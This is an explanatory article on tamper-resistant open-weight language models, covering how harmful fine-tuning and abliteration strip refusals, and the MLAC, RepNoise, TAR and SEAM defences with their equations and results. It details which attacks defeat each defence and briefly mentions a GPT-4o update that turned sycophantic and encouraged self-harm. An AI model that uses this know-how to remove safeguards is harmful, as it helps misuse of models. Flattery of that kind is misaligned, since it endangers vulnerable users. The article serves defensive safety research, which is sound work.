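# Self-destructing AI models: capability collapse as a defence against harmful fine-tuning of open weights

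## What problem are self-destructing models meant to solve?

A self-destructing model is an AI model designed to become useless for a harmful purpose if someone retrains it for that purpose. Researchers propose the idea mainly for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them, but people who download the models can cheaply undo that training. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and a first test of success. Newer designs also aim to destroy the retrained model's general abilities, so that it produces only repeated or meaningless text.

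### Weights, loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes an answer by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. The formula contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store everything the model has learned.

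Training sets the weights. A program runs an example text through the model and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted that text. The usual loss for one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave it 1%, the loss is about 4.6; if it gave it 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The program then works out the gradient: a list, with one entry per weight, of how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss a little. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round of training is

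$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Developers first repeat this over enormous amounts of text, which gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on such requests paired with refusals, and often train them further using human ratings.

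Harmful fine-tuning works the same way. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes the attacker as minimising an ordinary language-modelling loss over pairs of harmful prompts and harmful responses. The calculation is the same whatever the examples contain.

### Why refusals come off so cheaply

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid customisation service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful examples. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an answer with the worst possible grade 1.8% of the time, and Llama 0.3%. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the figures were 88.8% and 50.0%, and with fifty examples Llama reached 80.3%. The ten-example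 job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had stopped refusing in general rather than just memorising ten bad answers.

The original safety training had used thousands or millions of data points. Qi and colleagues concluded that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later argued in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a model picks up harmful knowledge in its first round of training, and that safety training leaves this knowledge in place but reroutes harmful requests to a refusal.

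The evidence comes from models fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while a comparison model trained to answer science questions lost only about 10% in accuracy. One of the models that had stopped refusing still contained the signal for refusal, but a signal for compliance had become stronger. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without changing any weights. These experiments explain accidental damage more directly than attacks, since the training data contained nothing harmful. But if the account is right, attacks are also easy, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model and the attacker only has to break its connection to refusal.

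### Accidents and attacks

Ordinary users can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to when they fine-tune it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering and distinguishes it from malicious tampering, where the user intends to remove the safeguard.

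Deliberate removal of safeguards is common too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had stripped out their safeguards. This count indicates the scale of removal but is little evidence of harmful intent, because the developer of one removal tool regards refusals as censorship and many downloaders may agree. Some of these models also didn't go through harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration disables the small part of a model that governs refusal, and a defence built to react to harmful training might not react to it.

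The defence must block harmful fine-tuning while allowing legitimate fine-tuning. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents wants the model to keep working and, ideally, to keep refusing harmful requests. If that training triggers the defence, a legitimate product is destroyed. An attacker will look for a way to fine-tune the model without triggering the defence.

### Why the usual controls do not reach a private copy

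A company that keeps its model on its own servers has other protections. It can filter prompts and answers, watch for suspicious use, check customers' identities and close their accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why few of these protections carry over to open-weight models. Whoever runs the model can switch off a filter released alongside it, because the filter is a separate piece of software. Monitoring, identity checks and account bans only work when requests pass through the developer's computers, and requests to a private copy don't.

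Developers also cannot recall open weights once they are released. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Legal controls are unreliable too, because licences bind only people who can be identified and taken to court. Meta vetted the people who asked for its first Llama model, but the weights still appeared on BitTorrent, as Henderson and colleagues recount.

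Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning concerns fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and the provider does the training, rather than open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) points out that offering such a service brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open one. However, the provider still controls the training algorithm, can filter or modify the uploaded data, and can try to repair the model afterwards, as *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes. An open-weight developer gives up these options on release, so any defence has to be built into the model beforehand.

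Safeguards for open-weight models therefore have to be built into the weights themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) states that, to be effective, these safeguards must be tamper-resistant, meaning hard to remove by changing the weights.

### The attacker and the defender

The attacker in this problem has the complete model file and can read every weight, change any of them, and choose and carefully tune any training method. If their copy breaks, they can go back to the original download and try something else. But they are short of money and data. Someone who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch would not need the released one, and no property of the released weights could stop them.

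The developer has to defend the model before releasing it, because it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. It also never sees the attacker's data. Most defences assume that the developer has harmful examples similar, but not identical, to the attacker's, so it must decide in advance which harms to guard against. The developer can, however, simulate an attack before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous a misused copy could get. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

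Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives more unsafe answers and largely keeps its general abilities. In their main tests, they allow a relative loss of at most 10% on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They added the second condition because some attacked models score as harmful by complying with every request, but are too damaged to give any useful help. The designers of self-destructing models want every attack to leave the model that damaged.

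### Slowing, removing, collapsing

Defences against harmful fine-tuning pursue three aims that are easy to confuse.

One approach is to slow harmful learning, so that the model needs more examples or more training steps before it can assist with harm. Casper and colleagues doubt that any defence can do more, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical hope is to make the attack onerous. But they note that even when a model resists thousands of training steps, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

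Another aim is to remove the harmful knowledge so that fine-tuning cannot restore it. The usual method is unlearning, which is training meant to remove or suppress particular knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge more than it removes it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

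The remaining aim is capability collapse, in which harmful fine-tuning destroys the model's general ability, including its ability to form sentences. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, chose this aim after testing two unlearning-based defences on Llama-2-7b. Both defences worked at first, but with further harmful fine-tuning the model's answers became about as harmful as those of an undefended model. Within a few hundred steps, the loss on harmful examples had also fallen as far as the undefended model's. They attribute this to the model's general adaptability. A model that can reason and learn quickly will relearn a harmful task even after the specific knowledge has been removed, so they argue that the defence has to remove the adaptability itself. In their design, a triggered model gives the same fixed word whatever the input. They designed it for a fine-tuning service, where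 the attacker controls only the data, which is a less demanding test than open weights.

Wang and colleagues, who do assume an attacker with full access, also argue that existing defences make attacks harder but leave the model "trainable" on harmful data. Each step along the harmful gradient still lowers the harmful loss, so an attacker who trains harder or longer eventually succeeds. They propose shaping the weights so that those same steps damage everything else the model can do, a construction known as a gradient trap.

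Yi and colleagues' experiment fits the argument from adaptability, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the two methods never removed the knowledge. If the simpler explanation is right, a developer could do better by keeping dangerous material out of the training text from the start, but if adaptability is the cause, even perfect removal would fail. The simpler explanation has some support, since Casper and colleagues find that filtering out whole scientific domains seems to build more durable safeguards. The AI Security Institute agrees that filtering often takes much more computing to undo than later interventions do, although in its own study of protein models the protection was not necessarily durable.

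A better argument for collapse is that models can use information from documents they are given. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them once it had a textbook or scientific paper to read. Lack of knowledge doesn't protect against this, but collapse would if it destroyed the model's ability to read.

Yi and colleagues call their effect "model collapse", but the term also has an older, unrelated meaning: the deterioration of models trained on text that other models wrote. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) simulated this with Llama2-7B and found that by the tenth round the model repeated phrases and produced templated or meaningless sequences. The output can look much the same in both cases, but the older kind of collapse is an unwanted side effect of the training data rather than a deliberate defence.

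### The 2023 proposal: no head start

Henderson and colleagues wrote before these collapse designs existed, and despite the name "self-destructing models", their goal is closest to slowing harmful fine-tuning. They use the name for models produced by task blocking, which means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a harmful task but remains useful for the tasks its developer wants. Harmful adaptation should take so many resources that an adversary "would rather start from scratch".

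That phrase translates into a measurement. Give an attacker a fixed number of examples and let them do their best with the released model. Then let them do their best with a model of the same design whose weights are random numbers, one that has learned nothing. Write B for the attacker's best result from a given set of starting weights w:

$$B_n(w) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(w, D_n))$$

The few-shot performance improvement, E, is the gap between the two best results:

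$$E_n(\theta) = B_n(\theta) - B_n(\theta^{r})$$

- θ stands for the weights of the released model, and θʳ for the random weights.
- Dₙ is the attacker's dataset, with n examples of the harmful task.
- f is one way of adapting a model to that data, such as fine-tuning with a particular set-up, and 𝓕 is the collection of ways the attacker can try. A richer attacker has a larger 𝓕.
- M measures performance on the harmful task after adaptation, with higher meaning better for the attacker.
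- The "max" means that the attacker keeps the best result found.

Suppose that an attacker with 100 examples can reach at best 85% accuracy starting from the released weights and 60% starting from random ones. The released weights therefore improve accuracy by 25 percentage points. Henderson and colleagues average this improvement over datasets of different sizes, and for an ideal self-destructing model the average is zero or less. They also define a measure of how much computing power an attacker saves by starting from the released model to reach a given level of performance, but they left its study to later work.

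The baseline is sensible because it isolates what the release adds, but it means that the score measures an attacker's head start rather than the danger. On an easy task a random model also does well, so an attacker can succeed even when the score is zero. Henderson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to stop a small language model from identifying the gender of people in short biographies while keeping its ability to identify their professions. With the original texts, a random model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left almost no head start to remove, so they had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their". On the altered texts, their training method, MLAC, held simulated attackers to nearly the accuracy they would have had from random weights.

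The same standard is much harder for a modern chatbot to meet. A model with random weights produces gibberish after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, so a chatbot that met the standard for malware would have to produce something close to gibberish when asked to write it after the attack. Henderson and colleagues required this failure only on the blocked task, while Wang and colleagues, who credit them with the concept, extend it to everything the attacked model can do.

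## How did the first methods try to make harmful fine-tuning fail?

Before anyone designed a model to collapse, researchers looked for starting weights that would make harmful fine-tuning work poorly. MLAC did this in 2023 on a very small model. In 2024, RepNoise and TAR tried it on chatbots with seven or eight billion weights. MLAC and TAR simulate fine-tuning attacks during training, while RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful text.

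### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues based meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) on meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will perform after further training. MLAC looks for starting weights from which a model learns one particular task as slowly as possible, whereas other researchers had used meta-learning to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly.

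The method runs one loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attacker: it copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop measures how well the copy does the harmful task after each step. It then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have gone worse, while keeping the model good at a task the developer wants. One round of the outer loop is

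$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_{\theta}\left(\ell_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)\right)$$

- θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, and θₖ for the simulated attacker's weights after k steps.
- ℓ_wanted is the loss on the wanted task, and ℓ_harm the loss on the harmful one.
- η is the size of the step, as before.

The minus sign before the sum means that training pushes the harmful loss up. Unlike earlier methods, MLAC measures this loss on the attacked copies rather than on the released weights. With K set to zero, MLAC becomes an older technique called adversarial censoring, which removes an ability from the model as it stands without accounting for later fine-tuning. The wanted-task term is there to stop training from ruining the whole network, which is the easiest way to make every attack fail.

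Henderson and colleagues also had to close a loophole. When a task has only two possible answers, a model gets the highest loss by being confidently wrong every time, but an attacker only has to swap the labels to make that model accurate. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker correct the model's outputs before the outer loop measures the loss, which modestly improved the blocking.

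Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small model that classifies text, in the experiment on gender and professions described earlier. After 50,000 rounds of training, each attacker got 50 trials to find the best way of fine-tuning the model, and the researchers repeated this search with six random seeds. They let the attackers choose their set-up using the full evaluation data, which a real attacker with few examples could not do. Even so, the attackers did only about as well as if they had started from random weights, however many examples they had. Adversarial censoring, by contrast, seemed to have no effect once the attackers had fine-tuned the model.

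Simulating 16 steps was enough for this result, even though the real attackers took up to 1,000. If that held for larger models, a developer could defend against long attacks by simulating short ones, which takes far less compute.

Henderson and colleagues tested the blocked model only against ordinary fine-tuning, which the simulated attacker had also used, and left more advanced methods to later work. The blocked model learned to identify professions from fewer examples than an ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on that task, so the result is only weak evidence that a customer could teach it something new. The researchers also noted that an attacker could escape the block by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the expensive original training. Their suggestions for future work included hiding self-destruct triggers in a model's architecture.

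### Replacing harmful representations with noise

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argued that meta-learning can require too much compute for large language models. Their method, RepNoise, changes the model's representations without simulating attacks. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which the next layer takes as input. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful text resemble random noise, so that they contain little information that fine-tuning could use.

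The loss has three parts:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
- ℓ_ascent is the ordinary loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it.
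- α and β set how much the noise and ascent parts count.

The noise part is needed because a model can give harmful answers a low probability in its last layers while its earlier layers still process harmful text normally. An attacker then only has to repair the last layers. When Rosati and colleagues tested a version without the noise part, its harmfulness score was 26% after the weakest attack but between 64% and 77% after stronger attacks, about as high as an undefended model's.

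With all three parts, the results were much better. The attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset, at three levels of intensity. They raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5% to between 47% and 74%, but the RepNoise model's only to between 8% and 13%. Training the model on 10,000 extra refusals gave no protection. RepNoise lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most two percentage points, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the undefended one.

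Further experiments suggest that the defence has to reach the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first third of the layers while installing RepNoise, attacks raised the harmfulness score to over 70%. Freezing the last third made almost no difference. They also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text from the model's representations. It did significantly worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore its accuracy. They take this as evidence that RepNoise removes information about harm and that the attack doesn't bring it back. However, the classifier tests whether the representations separate harmful from harmless text, not whether the model can write a harmful answer.

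Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to push harmfulness past a threshold, and call a defence viable if that number is more than the attacker can run. By this definition, RepNoise is meant to delay an attack, and the RepNoise paper reports that a thorough search for stronger attacks can still defeat it. RepNoise also protected against five categories of harm left out of the defence training, but those examples came from the same dataset, and attacks with a different set of harmful questions could break it. Harmless training may also weaken the defence. One attack brought the RepNoise model's harmfulness score to 8%, but to 27% when the model had first been fine-tuned on one of the five writing tasks.

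The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences installed before release may share this kind of limit against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### A test of weapons-related knowledge

A harmfulness score mostly shows whether a model will comply with harmful requests. For weapons, it matters more whether the model knows anything useful. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

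The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, because publishing questions that asked for it directly would help attackers. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

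To check whether the public questions are a good stand-in for more sensitive ones, they used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports the test for biology, but they did not report a similar check for the other two subjects.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called CUT, also known as RMU (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026). It changes the model's representations of hazardous text and is designed to leave its other representations unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chatbot, it cut the biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But Li and colleagues intended CUT mainly for models that stay on a company's servers, and they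 state that it does not prevent relearning in open models.

### Simulated attacks on a chatbot

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied MLAC's approach to chatbots. Wang and colleagues describe the paper's method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), as an adapted and improved version of MLAC. TAR has two stages.

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not be hard to remove. For weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to map each token of hazardous text to its own random list of numbers, an idea close to RepNoise. The second stage makes the safeguard hard to remove by simulating attacks on it. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

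$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

- a is a simulated attack, and a(θ) the weights it produces.
- 𝔼 is the average over the simulated attacks.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed.
- L_retain is the retain loss, which is low when the released model still works normally.
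- The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

The retain loss adds the ordinary loss on harmless text to a penalty for changing the model's representations of that text. The tamper-resistance loss was harder to design. MLAC pushes the attacker's loss up, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a chatbot, the model learned to resist only the start of the attack. The simulated attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and was low again later in the attack.

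They replaced this target with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. The model they used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so at maximum entropy each token has a probability of 1/128,256, and the loss is about 11.76 whatever the right token is. These uniform predictions contain no information about the right token, whereas confidently wrong predictions still do, as Henderson and colleagues found with their swapped labels. With the entropy target, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

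Another obstacle was the amount of computation needed to calculate exactly how a small change to billions of starting weights would alter the result of a whole attack, which makes the exact calculation impractical. TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original weights. It also gets several simulated attacks from one run, because the weights partway through a long attack are the result of a shorter one.

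For each of the three WMDP subjects, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of training against six simulated attackers, each taking 64 steps. They then tested the finished models with 26 attackers for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them taking 500 steps. The attackers differed in their data and training methods, and some used data that was not used in TAR's training. The scores below are accuracies on a 3,668-question version of WMDP, and the scores after attack are averages over all attackers.

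| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Both methods bring the released model's accuracy close to guessing, but RMU loses most of its protection under attack, while TAR keeps most of it. The biosecurity results are the most informative, because in the other subjects even the undefended model scored only about 20 points above guessing. The protection also lowered accuracy on unrelated general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack.

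When the model was trained without the simulated attacks, its biosecurity score after attack was 61.6%, so the first stage alone gives little lasting protection. When it was trained without the first stage, its score after attack was still only 35.5%, but it scored 47.3% before any attack.

As with MLAC, simulating short attacks protected against longer ones, and simulating more steps made the protection last longer. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.1%. With LLMU, another unlearning method, the same attack recovered the knowledge in under 20 steps. But after outside testers found problems with the first release of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training data in different orders. The results agreed for only the first 500 steps and varied after that.

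TAR was also less reliable against attacks unlike the simulated ones, including some that train only a small set of added weights. A two-phase attack raised an early version's biosecurity score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one, but developers can do this only for attacks that somebody has thought of before the release.

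TAR worked much less well for refusals than for specialised knowledge. The aim was a chatbot that keeps declining harmful requests after an attack, but attackers still got harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests from the TAR model, compared with 72.5% from the same chatbot with ordinary refusal training.

### When the attacker keeps going

These methods are designed to slow harmful learning, and none is designed to damage the rest of the model. If an attack on a RepNoise model hasn't worked after 300 steps, the attacker still has a working chatbot and can continue training it. The failed steps use some computing time, but they also bring the attacker closer to success.

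Yi and colleagues measured how long such a defence delays an attacker. The two defences in the Llama-2-7b experiment described earlier were RepNoise and negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from harmful answers. With 500 harmful training examples, the defended models caught up with the undefended one after about 400 steps. Their loss on harmful text started higher but fell just as quickly, so the defences had not slowed the learning itself.

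Their results on Gemma2-9B, a newer model, follow the same pattern. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 7.1% and the NPO model 1.2%. After 500 examples, the scores were 65.5% and 61.0%. RepNoise had higher scores than NPO in both cases, at 10.0% and 62.6%.

The RepNoise figures are hard to reconcile with those of Rosati and colleagues, whose model stayed at or below 13% after 10,000 examples. Yi and colleagues were proposing a rival method and trained their own version of RepNoise. They applied it by training a small set of added weights, which may have made it weaker than the original. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that RepNoise is sensitive to how it is set up. But Tamirisa and colleagues found that RepNoise gave little protection against their attacks too, so a weaker version is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

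After harmful fine-tuning, the models could also still write. Yi and colleagues print the models' answers to one offensive prompt, and the NPO and RepNoise models both answer in fluent English. Tamirisa and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that many of the older defences left general knowledge largely intact after an attack.

When TAR kept weapons-related knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this acceptable because "the responsibility falls on the attacker" to keep the model working, although they noted that an honest user with contaminated data could suffer the same damage. TAR therefore produced some of the damage that later designs aim for, but as a side effect. Its tamper-resistance loss concerns only hazardous text, and nothing in the training requires a successful attack to ruin the model.

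Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the original self-destructing models to the lack of a link between the wanted task and the harmful one. MLAC adds together a separate term for each task, so an attacker who finds a way to lower the harmful loss can keep everything else the model has learned.

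## How does a gradient trap make a model collapse?

SEAM, short for self-destructive language model, links harmful tasks to wanted ones, which MLAC did not do. Wang and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its gradient trap is meant to make every training step towards harmful answers damage everything else the model can do. Light training should then leave a model that still refuses harmful requests, while heavy training should leave one that can't write a sentence.

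### Two gradients in opposite directions

SEAM uses two gradients of the same model. The harmful gradient comes from harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and an attacker's training moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. The benign gradient comes from ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, and it shows how a small change to the weights would affect the model's general ability.

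One can picture a gradient as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. If the two arrows point roughly the same way, a step that lowers the harmful loss lowers the benign loss too. If they point in opposite directions, the same step raises the benign loss. SEAM measures the angle between them with cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

- g_h is the harmful gradient and g_b the benign gradient, both at the weights θ.
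- The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
- ‖g‖ is the length of an arrow.

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Wang and colleagues call this the self-destructive loss. Training lowers losses, so adding this one pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions.

### An example with two weights

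Suppose a model has only two weights, with a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a benign gradient of (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8.

An attacker takes a step of 0.1 against the harmful gradient. This lowers the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second where it was. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied, entry by entry, by the change in the weights:

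$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}} \approx 1 \times (-0.1) + 0 \times 0 = -0.1$$

$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}} \approx (-0.8) \times (-0.1) + 0.6 \times 0 = +0.08$$

The attacker has lowered the harmful loss by 0.1 but raised the benign loss by 0.08. If the benign gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.08, and the attack would have improved the model's general ability as well.

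Conversely, a customer who takes a step of 0.1 against the benign gradient lowers the benign loss by 0.1 and raises the harmful loss by 0.08. Benign fine-tuning should therefore move the model away from harmful answers without setting off the trap.

The example leaves out three complications, and only experiments can show how much they matter. First, the damage from a step depends on the length of the benign gradient as well as its direction, and cosine similarity ignores length. A well-trained model predicts ordinary text well, so its benign gradient may be short and the first few steps may do little damage. Second, the gradients change as the weights move, but SEAM sets the angle only at the starting weights. Third, unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some other direction lowers the harmful loss without raising the benign one.

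### Making the attack longer

A short attack might end before it has damaged the model much. SEAM therefore has a second term, the unlearning loss, which raises the model's loss on harmful answers before release. The attacker then has to take more steps to make the model harmful, and those steps damage it further. Wang and colleagues describe this as lengthening the path to harmful recovery.

Left alone, the unlearning loss would ruin the model, because nothing limits how high a loss can go. The researchers take the logarithm of the harmful loss, which weakens the push as the loss rises. They also add a third term, the utility preservation loss, which trains the model to answer harmful questions with refusals. The full loss is

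$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

- L_ul is the unlearning loss: the ordinary loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed, after the logarithm.
- L_up is the utility preservation loss: the ordinary loss on refusals.
- L_sd is the self-destructive loss.
- α and β set the balance. Wang and colleagues used 1 and 0.01.

Oddly, SEAM's term for preserving usefulness contains only refusals. TAR and other methods train on harmless text for this purpose, while SEAM uses it only to calculate the benign gradient. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for using refusals. Some models refuse poorly to begin with and need to learn what to say in place of a harmful answer. They also found that refusals preserved general ability better than harmless text did. They think this is because the refusals counteract the unlearning loss on the same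 prompts, which keeps the model's representations of those prompts stable.

The training data is a small set of 4,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, GPT-4o's refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. Training takes 500 steps. When the researchers replaced Alpaca with mathematics problems, the protected model still collapsed under strong attacks, so the trap doesn't seem to depend on the choice of harmless text.

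### Measuring the angle without the full calculation

Lowering the cosine similarity requires calculating how the angle between the two gradients would change if each weight moved slightly. A gradient is already a list of rates of change, so this calculation involves second derivatives, the rates at which those rates change. For a model with n weights, the second derivatives form an n × n table called the Hessian. Llama-2-7b has about 7 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or store.

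The exact gradient of the self-destructive loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h\,\delta_h}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{H_b\,\delta_b}{\|g_b\|}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \qquad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

- H_h and H_b are the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses.
- A bar means that the arrow has been rescaled to length 1.
- c is the current cosine similarity.

Changing the harmful gradient's length doesn't change its angle to the benign gradient. Only changes at right angles to the harmful gradient do, and δ_h points in that direction. It is the benign gradient minus the part that lies along the harmful gradient. In the two-weight example, the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and δ_h is (0, 0.6).

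The formula uses each Hessian only multiplied by a single direction, and this product has a simple meaning. It is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. The program can estimate it by moving the weights a tiny distance, calculating the gradient again and comparing:

$$H_h\,\delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

This is called a finite difference, and it works like estimating a car's acceleration from two speedometer readings taken a moment apart. The same method gives the product for the benign loss. The self-destructive term then needs four ordinary gradients per training step, two at the current weights and two at slightly shifted ones, instead of a Hessian. The term still roughly triples SEAM's training time.

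The distance ε that the weights move must be small enough for the two readings to give the rate of change at the starting point, but large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference between them. Wang and colleagues used 0.001. In their tests, a value of one millionth, or of 0.01 and above, either harmed the model before any attack or weakened the collapse. They also prove a limit on the estimate's error, but the theorem does not cover whether an attacked model will collapse.

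### Attacks on Llama-2-7b

In their main test, the researchers fine-tuned protected and undefended copies of Llama-2-7b on 1,000 harmful examples that SEAM's training had not used. They ran the attack at five intensities, with 20 random seeds for each. A classifier rated how harmful the answers were. The zero-shot score is the average over four general benchmarks, mostly made up of four-option questions, so a model that only guesses scores around 25%.

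| Attack | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, zero-shot | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Second weakest | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Middle | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Second strongest | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

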